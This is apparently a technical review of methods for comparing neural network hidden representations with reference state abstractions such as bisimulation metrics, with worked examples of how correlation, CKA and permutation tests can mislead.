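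$$I(h;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right].$$

Mutual information here is the number of bits that the hidden state provides about the belief. It was estimated by training another network to distinguish true pairs of hidden state and belief from shuffled pairs, which gives a lower bound.

In one task, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a long corridor, and must remember this until it reaches the end. The task has 102 non-terminal states. An optimal agent always knows which one it is in and visits them equally often, so the mutual information cannot exceed $\log_2 102\approx 6.67$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 earned the maximum return. The correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in this task and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four.

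Mutual information doesn't depend on distances, so it avoids the problem of how far apart the groups should be. But it also doesn't penalize a network for keeping too much, so a hidden state that stored the entire history would get the maximum score. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore added variables that drifted at random and were irrelevant to the best action. During training, information about the relevant part of the belief generally rose and information about the irrelevant part fell. In the corridor task, both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal, except that one of the five types of network didn't discard the irrelevant information. With four irrelevant variables, that network also failed to achieve a high return.

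The choice of histories matters here for the same reason as the choice of states. For one type of network, Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on histories from increasingly random policies. The information still grew during training, even when all actions were random, but there was less of it when the policy was more random. These agents had taken 20% of their actions at random in training, so they had plenty of experience beyond what their preferred actions would have produced. The researchers didn't test agents that learn policies, though they expected similar results. Given the PPO results in the icy maze, such agents would be worth testing on histories other than their own.

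A Q*-irrelevance abstraction is a poor reference for a recurrent network. In the corridor, the optimal Q-values are the same whether the treasure lies up or down, so this abstraction merges the two cases until the agent reaches the end. A network that merged them would lose the signal before the agent needed it. A successful network can therefore match the belief but not this abstraction.

### Euclidean distance or cosine

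Adding the same vector to every state's activations leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged but changes the angles, as Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey of similarity measures. The next layer can cancel this shift by adjusting its biases, so cosine similarity can change even when the network's output does not. Subtracting the average activation first, as Halvagal and colleagues did, prevents this.

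Cosine similarity also ignores vector length. If a layer has a single neuron, which stores each state's value, and all values are positive, every activation vector points in the same direction and the cosine is 1 for every pair, as if the layer had merged all the states. Subtracting the average only partly fixes this, since each state then counts as either identical or opposite to every other. Euclidean distance is safer when the reference specifies how much states differ, not just which ones belong together.

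### What a correlation of 1 leaves open

Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each list of distances, so adding a constant to every distance has no effect. Suppose states $x$ and $x'$ are bisimilar and both are at distance 1 from $y$. A layer places $x$ and $x'$ at distance 1 from each other and both at distance 2 from $y$. Every distance is 1 too large, but the correlation is still 1. The layer meets Albers and colleagues' definition of a CMSR, although its distances are not proportional to the metric and it keeps two bisimilar states well apart.

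Rank correlations have the same blind spot. In neuroscience it can be an advantage, as Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, explain. Measurement noise makes even identical brain responses look different, which adds a roughly constant amount to all squared distances if the noise affects every condition equally. But most hidden layers give exactly the same activations each time they receive the same input, so a distance of zero is meaningful and there is little reason to ignore it. For lists in which zero is meaningful, Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend leaving out the subtraction of averages:

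$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} d_E(i,j)\,d_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} d_E(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} d_B(i,j)^2}}.$$

This score is the cosine between the two lists of distances, not between activation vectors. It equals 1 only if the two lists are proportional. The layer described above scores 0.94.

The choice of summary can also change how two layers compare. The table uses the two earlier layers for the five-state task, one that stores only values and one that spaces the correct groups equally.

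| Summary | Layer that stores values | Layer with correct groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Kendall's $\tau_A$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cosine between the lists | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Both rank correlations favor the layer with the wrong groups, as Pearson correlation does, and the cosine can't tell the two apart.

Kendall's $\tau_A$ is the number of pairs of distances that the layer and the reference put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs count only in the total, so they count against the score. Nili and colleagues recommend $\tau_A$ for comparing a detailed reference with one that contains many ties, such as a partition into groups. In their simulated brain data, Spearman correlation ranked two coarse references above the one that had generated the data,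 while $\tau_A$ ranked the correct one first. However, $\tau_A$ can't reach 1 when the reference has ties. In the five-state task, the bisimulation metric scores only 0.87 when compared with itself.

### References that no layer can match

No layer could reproduce the bisimulation distances of the five-state task exactly. The same problem arises in a simpler task with a central state, three outer states and three actions, where every action leaves the agent where it is. In the central state, all actions earn 0.5. In each outer state, a different action earns 0 and the other two earn 1. If $c_R=1-c_T$, the distance between two states is their largest difference in reward, so the distances form a star with three arms, where the center is 0.5 from each outer state and the outer states are 1 apart.

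If two points in Euclidean space are 1 apart, a point 0.5 from each must be their midpoint. The center would therefore have to be the midpoint of the first and second outer states, and also of the first and third. That would put the second and third in the same place, although they should be 1 apart.

A layer can still place the outer states at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1 and the central state in the middle, about 0.58 from each corner. Its pairwise correlation with the metric is exactly 1, because the layer's distances and the metric's distances each take only two values, and the larger value occurs for the same pairs in both. The correlation can therefore be perfect even when no layer can match the reference.

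The star is one of many such cases, because we can turn any finite set of distances that satisfies the triangle inequality into a bisimulation metric. To do this, we give the task one action per state and set the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s$ to the desired distance between $s$ and $t$, scaled to at most 1. Before interpreting a score below 1, we should check what the best Euclidean arrangement would score.

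### Scoring the input and an untrained network

An untrained network keeps much of its input's layout, so a layer can score well without any training if the reference puts similar-looking inputs close together. In Albers's gridworld, the raw inputs scored from 0.015 to 0.251 depending on how they encoded one irrelevant feature. The minimum is therefore to report scores for the raw input and for several untrained networks with the same architecture, which show what the architecture alone does to the input.

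Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, give an extreme example with image classifiers. They made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to every parameter of a trained network, then compared their first layers on 20 images. The CKA between the two random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images.

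Their remedy is to remove the part of each similarity matrix that the input explains. If $K$ is the layer's matrix and $K^0$ the input's,

$$\hat K=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

After this correction, the similarity was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which is the order we would expect.

The same idea works for a reference abstraction. With an ordinary linear regression that includes a constant, it amounts to a partial correlation. Write $r_{LR}$ for the correlation between layer and reference, $r_{LI}$ for layer and input, and $r_{RI}$ for reference and input:

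$$r_{LR\cdot I}=\frac{r_{LR}-r_{LI}\,r_{RI}}{\sqrt{1-r_{LI}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{RI}^2}}.$$

Suppose a layer has a correlation of 0.6 with the reference and 0.9 with the input, and the input has a correlation of 0.6 with the reference. The partial correlation between the layer and the reference, controlling for the input, is only 0.17, so the layer's similarity to the input accounts for most of its score.

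We should report the corrected score alongside the original. If the input already arranges the states well, the agent doesn't need to rearrange them, and the correction lowers the score of a representation that may be good. The corrected score is better for measuring what training added. Cui and colleagues also assume that the input's influence is linear and additive, which they consider less certain in deeper layers. In their tests, the correction helped mainly in shallow layers.

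### Why pairs are not independent observations

The 180 states of Albers's gridworld form 16,110 pairs. If these were independent observations, a correlation of about 0.015 would be significant at the 5% level. But each state belongs to 179 pairs, and changing its activations can change all 179 distances. The pairs therefore provide much less evidence than 16,110 independent observations would.

A permutation test over states, also known as a Mantel test, takes this into account. We shuffle the states in one of the two distance matrices, moving rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation. Shuffling individual distances would be wrong, because the result would no longer be the distances among any set of states. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

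$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with } r_{\text{perm}}\ge r\}}{N+1}.$$

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a study that compares brain responses with models, uses this formula with 5,000 shuffles.

The five-state task is small enough to try all 120 orders. For the layer that stores only values, 12 of these orders give a correlation at least as high as the layer's 0.86, so the correct one-sided p-value is 0.10. Treating the 10 pairs of states as independent would give a p-value below 0.001. The correct p-value is higher partly because the layer gives three states the same activation, so many shuffles change nothing. The correlation also stays the same if B and D trade activations.

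Five states are too few for the test. Nili and colleagues note that it needs at least 7 items, since 6 have only 720 possible orders. Their software requires 20 items.

The test's null hypothesis is that the layer and the reference are unrelated. This is easy to reject, and an untrained network may pass the test just because its inputs resemble the reference. The test also can't show that a layer matches one reference better than another. To test that, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly resamples the items with replacement and measures how much the difference between the scores varies. It leaves out pairs made of two copies of the same item, because their distance is zero by definition.

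If a study includes every state of its task, it has no other states to generalize to. A claim about DQN or PPO in general depends on how much scores vary between training runs, and extra states cannot make up for training only a few networks.

### A benchmark for similarity measures

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image-recognition models and found that similarity measures differed widely in how well they separated trained from untrained networks. They calculated this separation as the gap between average scores relative to their spread. It was 3.70 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other, but only 0.53 for canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated combinations of neurons. A failure to distinguish a trained network from an untrained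 one may therefore be due to the measure.

The broadest comparison so far is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It applies 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Its six tests all have a known answer:

| Test | What a good measure should detect |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | networks with similar accuracy are more alike |
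| Outputs | networks with similar individual predictions are more alike |
| Random labels | networks trained on equally scrambled labels are more alike |
| Shortcuts | networks that rely on the same shortcut to the same degree are more alike |
| Augmentation | networks trained on similarly altered data are more alike |
| Layers | nearby layers of a network are more alike than distant ones |

No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. RSA, the family that includes the pairwise correlation, didn't stand out overall. Results also varied by test. In one vision network, for example, RSA separated the groups perfectly in the shortcut test, but its scores had almost no correlation with differences in accuracy (0.06).

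None of the 14 architectures is a reinforcement learning agent. The benchmark also compares networks with each other, not with a reference abstraction, so we can't use its rankings to choose a summary for comparing a DQN with a bisimulation metric.

The icy maze could provide a similar test for reinforcement learning. PPO agents trained without noise learned to ignore the signal, while those trained with 20% random actions still coped with the ice. A useful measure, computed over all combinations of location and signal, should score the second group as closer to a reference that keeps both location and signal. If the two groups score the same, the measure fails to detect an error that makes agents walk to the wrong goal.

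## High similarity scores without the same computation

In the simplified version of the icy maze, a layer that stored only the agent's location matched the reference perfectly on every state a well-trained agent visits, even though the layer lacked the signal that determines the right goal. Researchers have built similar cases outside reinforcement learning, using networks whose computations they controlled. These networks classify images or strings of bits, so the results may not carry over fully to agents, but the pairwise comparison works the same way.

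### Easy features dominate the distances

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 bits. The easy question was whether one particular bit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Each question had its own output. After training, the networks answered both perfectly on new inputs, so the two features mattered equally to the networks' behavior.

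In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then predicted the activations in the last hidden layer from the value of one feature at a time, and measured how much of the variance each feature explained. They report that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one.

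Variance matters here because it determines distances. If $z$ and $z'$ are the activation vectors of two randomly drawn inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2 = 2\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(z_k),$$

where the sum runs over the neurons. A feature that explains half of the variance therefore accounts for half of the average squared distance. Both features here have two equally common values, so ten times the variance means that the easy feature moves the activations about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as far as the hard one.

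A layer with two neurons illustrates the effect on the pairwise correlation. One neuron switches between 0 and 3.16 with the easy feature, and the other switches between 0 and 1 with the hard feature. The scores below are for a large random sample of inputs.

| Reference distance between two inputs | Pairwise correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 if the easy feature differs, otherwise 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 if the hard feature differs, otherwise 0 | 0.20 |
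| the number of features that differ | 0.83 |

The layer contains both features, but it matches the reference with only the easy one better than the reference with both. A layer that stored only the easy feature would score 0.71 against the reference with both, not far below 0.83, even though its network could only guess the answer to the hard question.

The same thing happens when we compare networks with each other. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, they trained each network on two features and, like Albers and colleagues, correlated Euclidean distances. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance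 gave similar results.

For an agent, the easy feature might be its position, which it can read directly from the input, and the hard one might be whether the key it carries fits the door ahead. If we compare the agent's layer with several state abstractions and pick the one with the highest correlation, we may pick one that leaves out whether the key fits, even though the agent uses that information at every door.

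### Why hard features take up less variance

One cause is that networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to account for more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1, a network could use one neuron for "at least one bit is 1" and another for "both bits are 1", and subtract the second from the first. Or it could use one neuron for "only the first bit is 1" and another for "only the second bit is 1", and add them. The first solution gives 01 and 10 the same activations and separates 00 from 11, while the second gives 00 and 11 the same activations and separates 01 from 10.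 Both solutions are correct on all four inputs, but the distances between activations in one have a correlation of −0.79 with those in the other over the six pairs of inputs.

In a large network, a mixture of such solutions spreads the variance over many directions that don't line up with the final answer. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by every combination of the bits that the hard feature depends on. This alone did not close the gap either. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

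This correction requires knowing in advance which features the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues see that as a serious obstacle for brains and language models. It is less of a problem in a small MDP, where we know all the variables and can report, alongside the pairwise correlation, how much variance each one explains.

The bias doesn't always favor easy features. In one image task, color was the easiest feature to learn, but residual networks (which have connections that skip layers) represented shape more strongly. Small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were slightly biased toward the hard feature. These experiments all involved classification, so we would have to measure the size and direction of the bias in a DQN or PPO agent.

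### Different features with the same distances

A high score can also come from a feature that is unrelated to the reference but happens to vary with it in the chosen inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network normally on small photographs in ten categories. For other networks, they altered one pixel in every photograph so that the pixel's position indicated the category. These networks learned to rely on the pixel alone, so they classified the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the originals.

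For one of these networks, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that categories close together in the normal network's representation also had pixels close together. On altered photographs, this network's RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixels were arranged differently. It was also low on photographs without the pixel.

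This case is artificial because the researchers copied the arrangement from the other network. In a further experiment, they instead used images from six categories and placed the pixels according to a simple hierarchy, with animate categories nearer to each other than to inanimate ones, and faces nearer to each other than to bodies. The resulting network matched activity in human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Many features of real images, such as color and texture, probably follow the same hierarchy. An earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), acknowledges that the experiments don't show that such features explain the scores in published studies.

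They mainly criticize comparisons between two complex systems. They consider it a good use of RSA to compare a system with a matrix derived from an explicit hypothesis. A bisimulation metric provides such a matrix. We then know what the reference distances mean, but we still don't know which feature of the states produces the distances in the layer.

A hidden layer can get a high similarity score even if it contains nothing about rewards. Suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells always heads for the goal at the right end, where it gets a reward of 1 at every step it stays. The discount factor is 0.9. If the hidden layer only copies the cell's number from the input, its correlation with the on-policy bisimulation metric is still 0.99, because cells further apart in the corridor also differ more in how soon the agent reaches the goal.

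If we move the goal to the middle cell, the same layer scores −0.33. The two end cells are now equivalent under the on-policy metric, but the layer places them furthest apart. An agent that had learned the abstraction would score well after training on either version. Training agents on both versions would therefore distinguish the two explanations, which a single task with the goal at one end can't do, no matter how many states it has.

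### The same distances from differently organized neurons

Even if the right features produce the distances, the score doesn't measure how those features are distributed across neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed this distribution in networks that classify handwritten digits by adding an auxiliary loss. The loss made neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike across images, so many of the layer's 800 neurons came to respond mainly to one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

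The table compares 20 ordinary networks with 20 specialized ones. The first four rows give similarity to the ordinary networks. Attribution, in the fifth row, is an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output for a digit.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialized networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organization of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |
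| Overlap in attribution between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences are statistically significant in the last three rows but not in the first three. The evidence on attribution is much stronger than that on robustness. The difference in accuracy is small and was not significant at any of the three strong levels of blur taken separately. Bertram and colleagues note that their loss changed several things at once, including how sharply neurons respond to their preferred digit and how neurons connect to each other.

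It makes sense that the similarity scores hardly changed, since rotations don't affect any of the three, and a rotation can turn specialized neurons into ones that respond to mixtures of features. For example, if one neuron stores whether the agent has the key and another stores whether the door is open, a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons depend on both facts.

A high correlation with a state abstraction is not evidence that the agent has a particular mechanism, such as a group of neurons that tracks the key. This limitation doesn't matter if we only want to know which states a layer represents as similar, because that doesn't depend on whether one neuron or fifty encode the difference between them.

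We also can't infer from a high score what most of the neurons do. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, Bertram and colleagues found that a random 5% of the neurons was enough for near-maximum RSA and CKA scores with the full population. A layer's match with a state abstraction could similarly come from a small part of the layer.

### A rare variable that decides costly actions

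How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on equally difficult features, those present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than those present in 50%, although the networks computed all of them perfectly. They suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they are trained on them more often. Part of the gap, however, follows from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature that is present with probability $p$ and moves the activations by a distance $\delta$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\delta^2$. For the same $\delta$, a feature present 10% of the time contributes 36% as much variance as one present half the time.

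In reinforcement learning, a rare variable may decide the most important actions. For example, a robot might sort parcels, half addressed to the left and half to the right. One parcel in 100 leaks, and the robot has to stop it, whatever its address. The correct action always earns a reward of 1. Sending an ordinary parcel the wrong way or stopping it earns 0, but sending a leaking parcel either way earns −99. The robot's actions don't affect which parcel comes next.

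A robot that handles every parcel correctly earns 100 per 100 parcels on average. One that ignores leaks earns 99 from the ordinary parcels and loses all 99 on the leaking one.

The parcels form three bisimilar groups: left, right and leaking. Because the action does not affect the next parcel, the bisimulation distance depends only on differences in reward. With $c_R=1$, it is 1 between ordinary parcels with different addresses and 100 between an ordinary parcel and a leaking one. A simpler reference would put any two parcels from different groups at distance 1. The table compares three possible layers with both references over a large random sample of parcels.

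| What the layer stores | Correlation with the simple reference | Correlation with the bisimulation metric |
|---|---|---|
| Address only | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| All three groups, equally far apart | 1 | 0.17 |
| Leak or no leak only | 0.14 | 0.999 |

With the simple reference, a layer that ignores leaks scores 0.98, only 0.02 less than a perfect one, even though it would lose the robot everything it earns. The difference is small because only about 2% of the pairs contain one leaking and one ordinary parcel, and the address also differs in half of these. The score doesn't depend on the penalty for a mistake, so it would still be 0.98 if we raised the penalty from 99 to a million.

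The bisimulation metric does take the cost into account, but it places the few pairs with one leaking parcel so far apart that they determine almost the entire correlation. A layer that stores only whether a parcel leaks scores 0.999, although the robot could then only guess where to send the 99% of parcels that don't leak. The layer with the correct groups scores 0.17 because its groups are equally far apart. With either reference, a single score can't show whether the layer contains both variables.

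### The case for similarity analysis

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that comparing representations can reveal everything a network computes, but they don't argue that researchers should stop doing it. The easy feature in their networks did control one of the outputs, and the networks trained on both questions resembled those trained on the easy one because they shared a computation.

Strongly represented features also affect later learning. The 2024 experiments included training new classifiers on top of the finished networks to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were good predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Which variables dominate the distances therefore matters to researchers who freeze an agent's hidden layer and train a new output layer for another task, as Albers and Wang did.

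But a small distance doesn't mean a weak effect on behavior. Lampinen and colleagues shifted activations along the direction that separated the two values of a feature. This flipped the network's answers about that feature, and it didn't change the answers about the other feature unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one.

Weighting all directions equally, regardless of their variance, would mostly add noise rather than solve the problem. The network has only two outputs, each a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so at most two directions in that layer can affect its answers.

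A bisimulation score of 0.1 is good evidence against the claim that a layer is close to the CMSR, because that claim is about distances. It is much weaker evidence that the layer lacks the information in the abstraction. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted too, so distances between these results should reveal almost nothing about their content, yet the final answer is correct once decrypted. There is no reason to expect an agent to learn this kind of computation, but it shows that a system can use information that is very hard to find in its representations.

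Confounds in the inputs are easier to remove in reinforcement learning than in studies of vision. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, call for experiments that manipulate images to remove them. This is hard with photographs because nobody has a full list of their features. In a gridworld or a simulated sorting machine, we can set every variable.

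We could draw a sample in which half the parcels leak. The layer that stores only the address would then score 0.26 against the simple reference instead of 0.98. We could also compare pairs of parcels with the same address, where only one leaks. In the address-only layer, the distance between them is always zero, so no later layer can use the leak to choose an action. If the distance is not zero in another layer, that layer distinguishes the two parcels, but only an intervention on the activations can show whether the robot acts on the difference.

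## Different similarity scores for the same function

Conversely, two networks can output the same Q-values in every state while their hidden layers get very different scores against the same reference. A low score, or one that keeps changing during training, is therefore not evidence that the agent acts differently.

### An invertible matrix between two layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze the simplest network that has a hidden layer. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies these by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $A$,

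$$W_2W_1x=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x,$$

so we can transform the hidden layer by $A$ and undo the change in the output weights. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs, the matrix of dot products between hidden activations changes from $X^{\mathsf T}W_1^{\mathsf T}W_1X$ to

$$X^{\mathsf T}W_1^{\mathsf T}\,(A^{\mathsf T}A)\,W_1X.$$

It is sure to stay the same only if $A^{\mathsf T}A$ is the identity, which means that $A$ is a rotation or a reflection.

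In an example task with three states and two actions, every episode ends after one action, so the Q-values are just the rewards. The rewards for left and right are 2 and 1 in $s_1$, 0 and 1 in $s_2$, and 1 and 2 in $s_3$. With $c_R=1$, the bisimulation distance between two states is the largest difference between their rewards for the same action. It is 2 between $s_1$ and $s_2$ and 1 for the other two pairs.

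Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons that store the two Q-values, so $W_2$ is the identity matrix. The distances between activations are 2, 1.41 and 1.41, and the pairwise correlation with the bisimulation metric is 1. Now triple the second neuron's activation and divide its output weight by 3:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

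In $s_3$, the activations change from (1, 2) to (1, 6), and the output is still 1 for left and $6/3=2$ for right. The Q-values in the other states don't change either. But the distances are now 2, 3.16 and 3.16, so the pair that should be furthest apart is the closest, and the correlation is −1.

The score changes this much because the task has only three pairs of states, and two of those pairs have equal distances. The change would usually be smaller in a larger task. The same rescaling also works in networks with ReLU, which most DQNs use, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number.

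Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, applied this kind of rescaling to three large image classifiers. The classifiers' outputs stayed exactly the same, but none of the eight similarity measures that returned a value was fully invariant to the rescaling. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis would be, but only because they are invariant to every invertible linear transformation, which is why Kornblith and colleagues rejected them. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered several layers to reach CKA scores they had chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the networks did.

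### Solutions with a unique similarity matrix

Braun and colleagues sort all the weights that minimize training error into nested or overlapping families by what else those weights minimize. Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

| Family | Also minimizes | Similarity matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | almost arbitrary |
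| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique |

To show how much freedom the first two families allow, the researchers gave a network 16 items to place in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task perfectly and made the hidden activations, plotted as an image, look like an elephant.

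In the last two families, only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer remains free, and neither affects the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific, because the training data fully determine their similarity matrix. With minimum representation norm, the matrix depends on the targets. If the network can fit the targets exactly and the columns of $Y$ are the targets, it is the matrix square root

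$$(Y^{\mathsf T}Y)^{1/2}.$$

When the weights have minimum norm, the hidden representation generally reflects the layout of the inputs as well. The two coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if each state has its own one-hot input.

If the targets are Q-values, the solution with minimum representation norm gives two states the same activations whenever all their Q-values are equal. It therefore groups states exactly as a Q*-irrelevance abstraction does, even when the states lead to different futures. This may explain the late drift toward Q-values in Albers's DQNs, although those networks were not linear and nothing forced their weights to be minimal.

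Even a unique similarity matrix may not match the reference. In the three-state task with one-hot inputs, the minimum-norm layer gives pairwise distances of 1.56, 1.28 and 0.81 between the states, which have a correlation of 0.78 with the bisimulation metric. The layer that stores the Q-values has a correlation of 1, but its weights are larger than necessary.

### Noise in the inputs and in the weights

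In the linear network, a task-specific representation neither generalizes better nor copes better with noisy inputs than the many others that compute the same function, so neither benefit explains why a network would learn one. The error on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which doesn't change when $A$ is inserted. Random noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which also depends only on this product. Least-squares solutions minimize this error, and their similarity matrices can still be almost anything.

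Noise in the weights is different. Noise in the output weights gets multiplied by the hidden activations, so large activations make it worse. Noise in the input weights passes through the output weights, so large output weights make that worse. With noise levels scaled to simplify the formula, and $P$ training examples, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\right),$$

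where $c$ is the same for all solutions. Only solutions with minimum representation norm minimize it, and their similarity matrix is unique. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore forces the network to use a task-specific representation.

The table shows the part of this error that differs between the three layers. All three produce the same Q-values.

| Hidden layer | Correlation with the bisimulation metric | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ |
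|---|---|---|
| Stores the Q-values | 1 | 13 |
| Second neuron tripled | −1 | 60.1 |
| Minimum norm | 0.78 | 8.6 |

The layer with the worst score is by far the most sensitive to noise, but the layer with the perfect score is not the most robust, so we can't use the correlation instead of measuring robustness.

The choice of solution also affects comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among the solutions of a small task and, like Albers, correlated the Euclidean distances in the networks' hidden layers. The correlation varied unpredictably when a least-squares solution was involved, even between networks that computed the same function. It stayed constant between task-specific networks, but a network with minimum representation norm did not perfectly match one with minimum weight norm, even when both computed the same function.

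### Checks in nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions of nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested particular changes. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

They also made four changes that preserve the output more strictly: rescaling neurons, duplicating neurons and halving their output weights, adding neurons with random inputs and no effect on the output, and changing input weights only in directions that never vary in the training images. The results followed the pattern the linear theory predicts. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. Noise in the images hurt only the networks with the last change. Noise in the weights hurt the networks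 with the other three, though it hurt those with duplicated neurons less because the copies partly averaged it out.

The theorems describe which solutions exist, not which ones training produces. Braun and colleagues started their digit classifiers from small weights because this tends to produce task-specific representations. Trained agents may therefore vary much less than the theorems allow, but Braun and colleagues did not test any reinforcement learning agents.

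### A code that can be rotated

Even small weights don't always leave just one similarity matrix. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this for inputs with a symmetry. In their simplest example, four ReLU neurons encode a direction $\theta$, which could be the heading of an agent in an open field. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and $\varphi$ sets where the first one points:

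$$h_i(\theta)=\max\big(0,\cos(\theta-\theta_i)\big),\qquad \theta_i=90^\circ\,(i-1)+\varphi.$$

For $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the activations for east are $(\cos\varphi,0,0,\sin\varphi)$ and those for north are $(\sin\varphi,\cos\varphi,0,0)$. Their dot product is $\rho=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. In the similarity matrix of east, north, west and south, each heading has similarity 1 with itself, $\rho$ with each of its two neighbors, and 0 with the opposite heading, because opposite headings never activate the same neuron.

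At $\varphi=0$, each of the four headings activates a single neuron and $\rho$ is 0. At $\varphi=45^\circ$, each heading activates two neurons, neighboring headings share one of them, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The network can recover the heading perfectly at every $\varphi$ by adding the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by the neuron's activation. For example, when the heading is east and $\varphi=45^\circ$, the neurons that prefer northeast and southeast each have an activation of 0.71, and the weighted sum points due east with length 1.

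More generally, rotating the code leaves average performance unchanged if all headings are equally common, the task treats all directions alike, and the output weights rotate along with the code. The similarity matrix stays the same for every pair of inputs exactly when an orthogonal matrix $O$ (a rotation or reflection of the activations) satisfies

$$h(g^{-1}x)=O\,h(x)\quad\text{for all inputs }x,$$

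where $g$ is the change to the input. Turning the ring's code by 90 degrees meets this condition, because it only reorders the neurons. Turning it by 45 degrees doesn't, since it changes the dot product between east and north from 0 to 0.5, and an orthogonal matrix preserves dot products.

This affects the score. For example, if the reference is the dot products between the headings, treated as arrows on a compass, CKA over the four headings is 0.82 at $\varphi=0$ and 1 at 45 degrees. The pairwise correlation is undefined at $\varphi=0$, because all six distances are 1.41, but it is 1 after even a tiny rotation.

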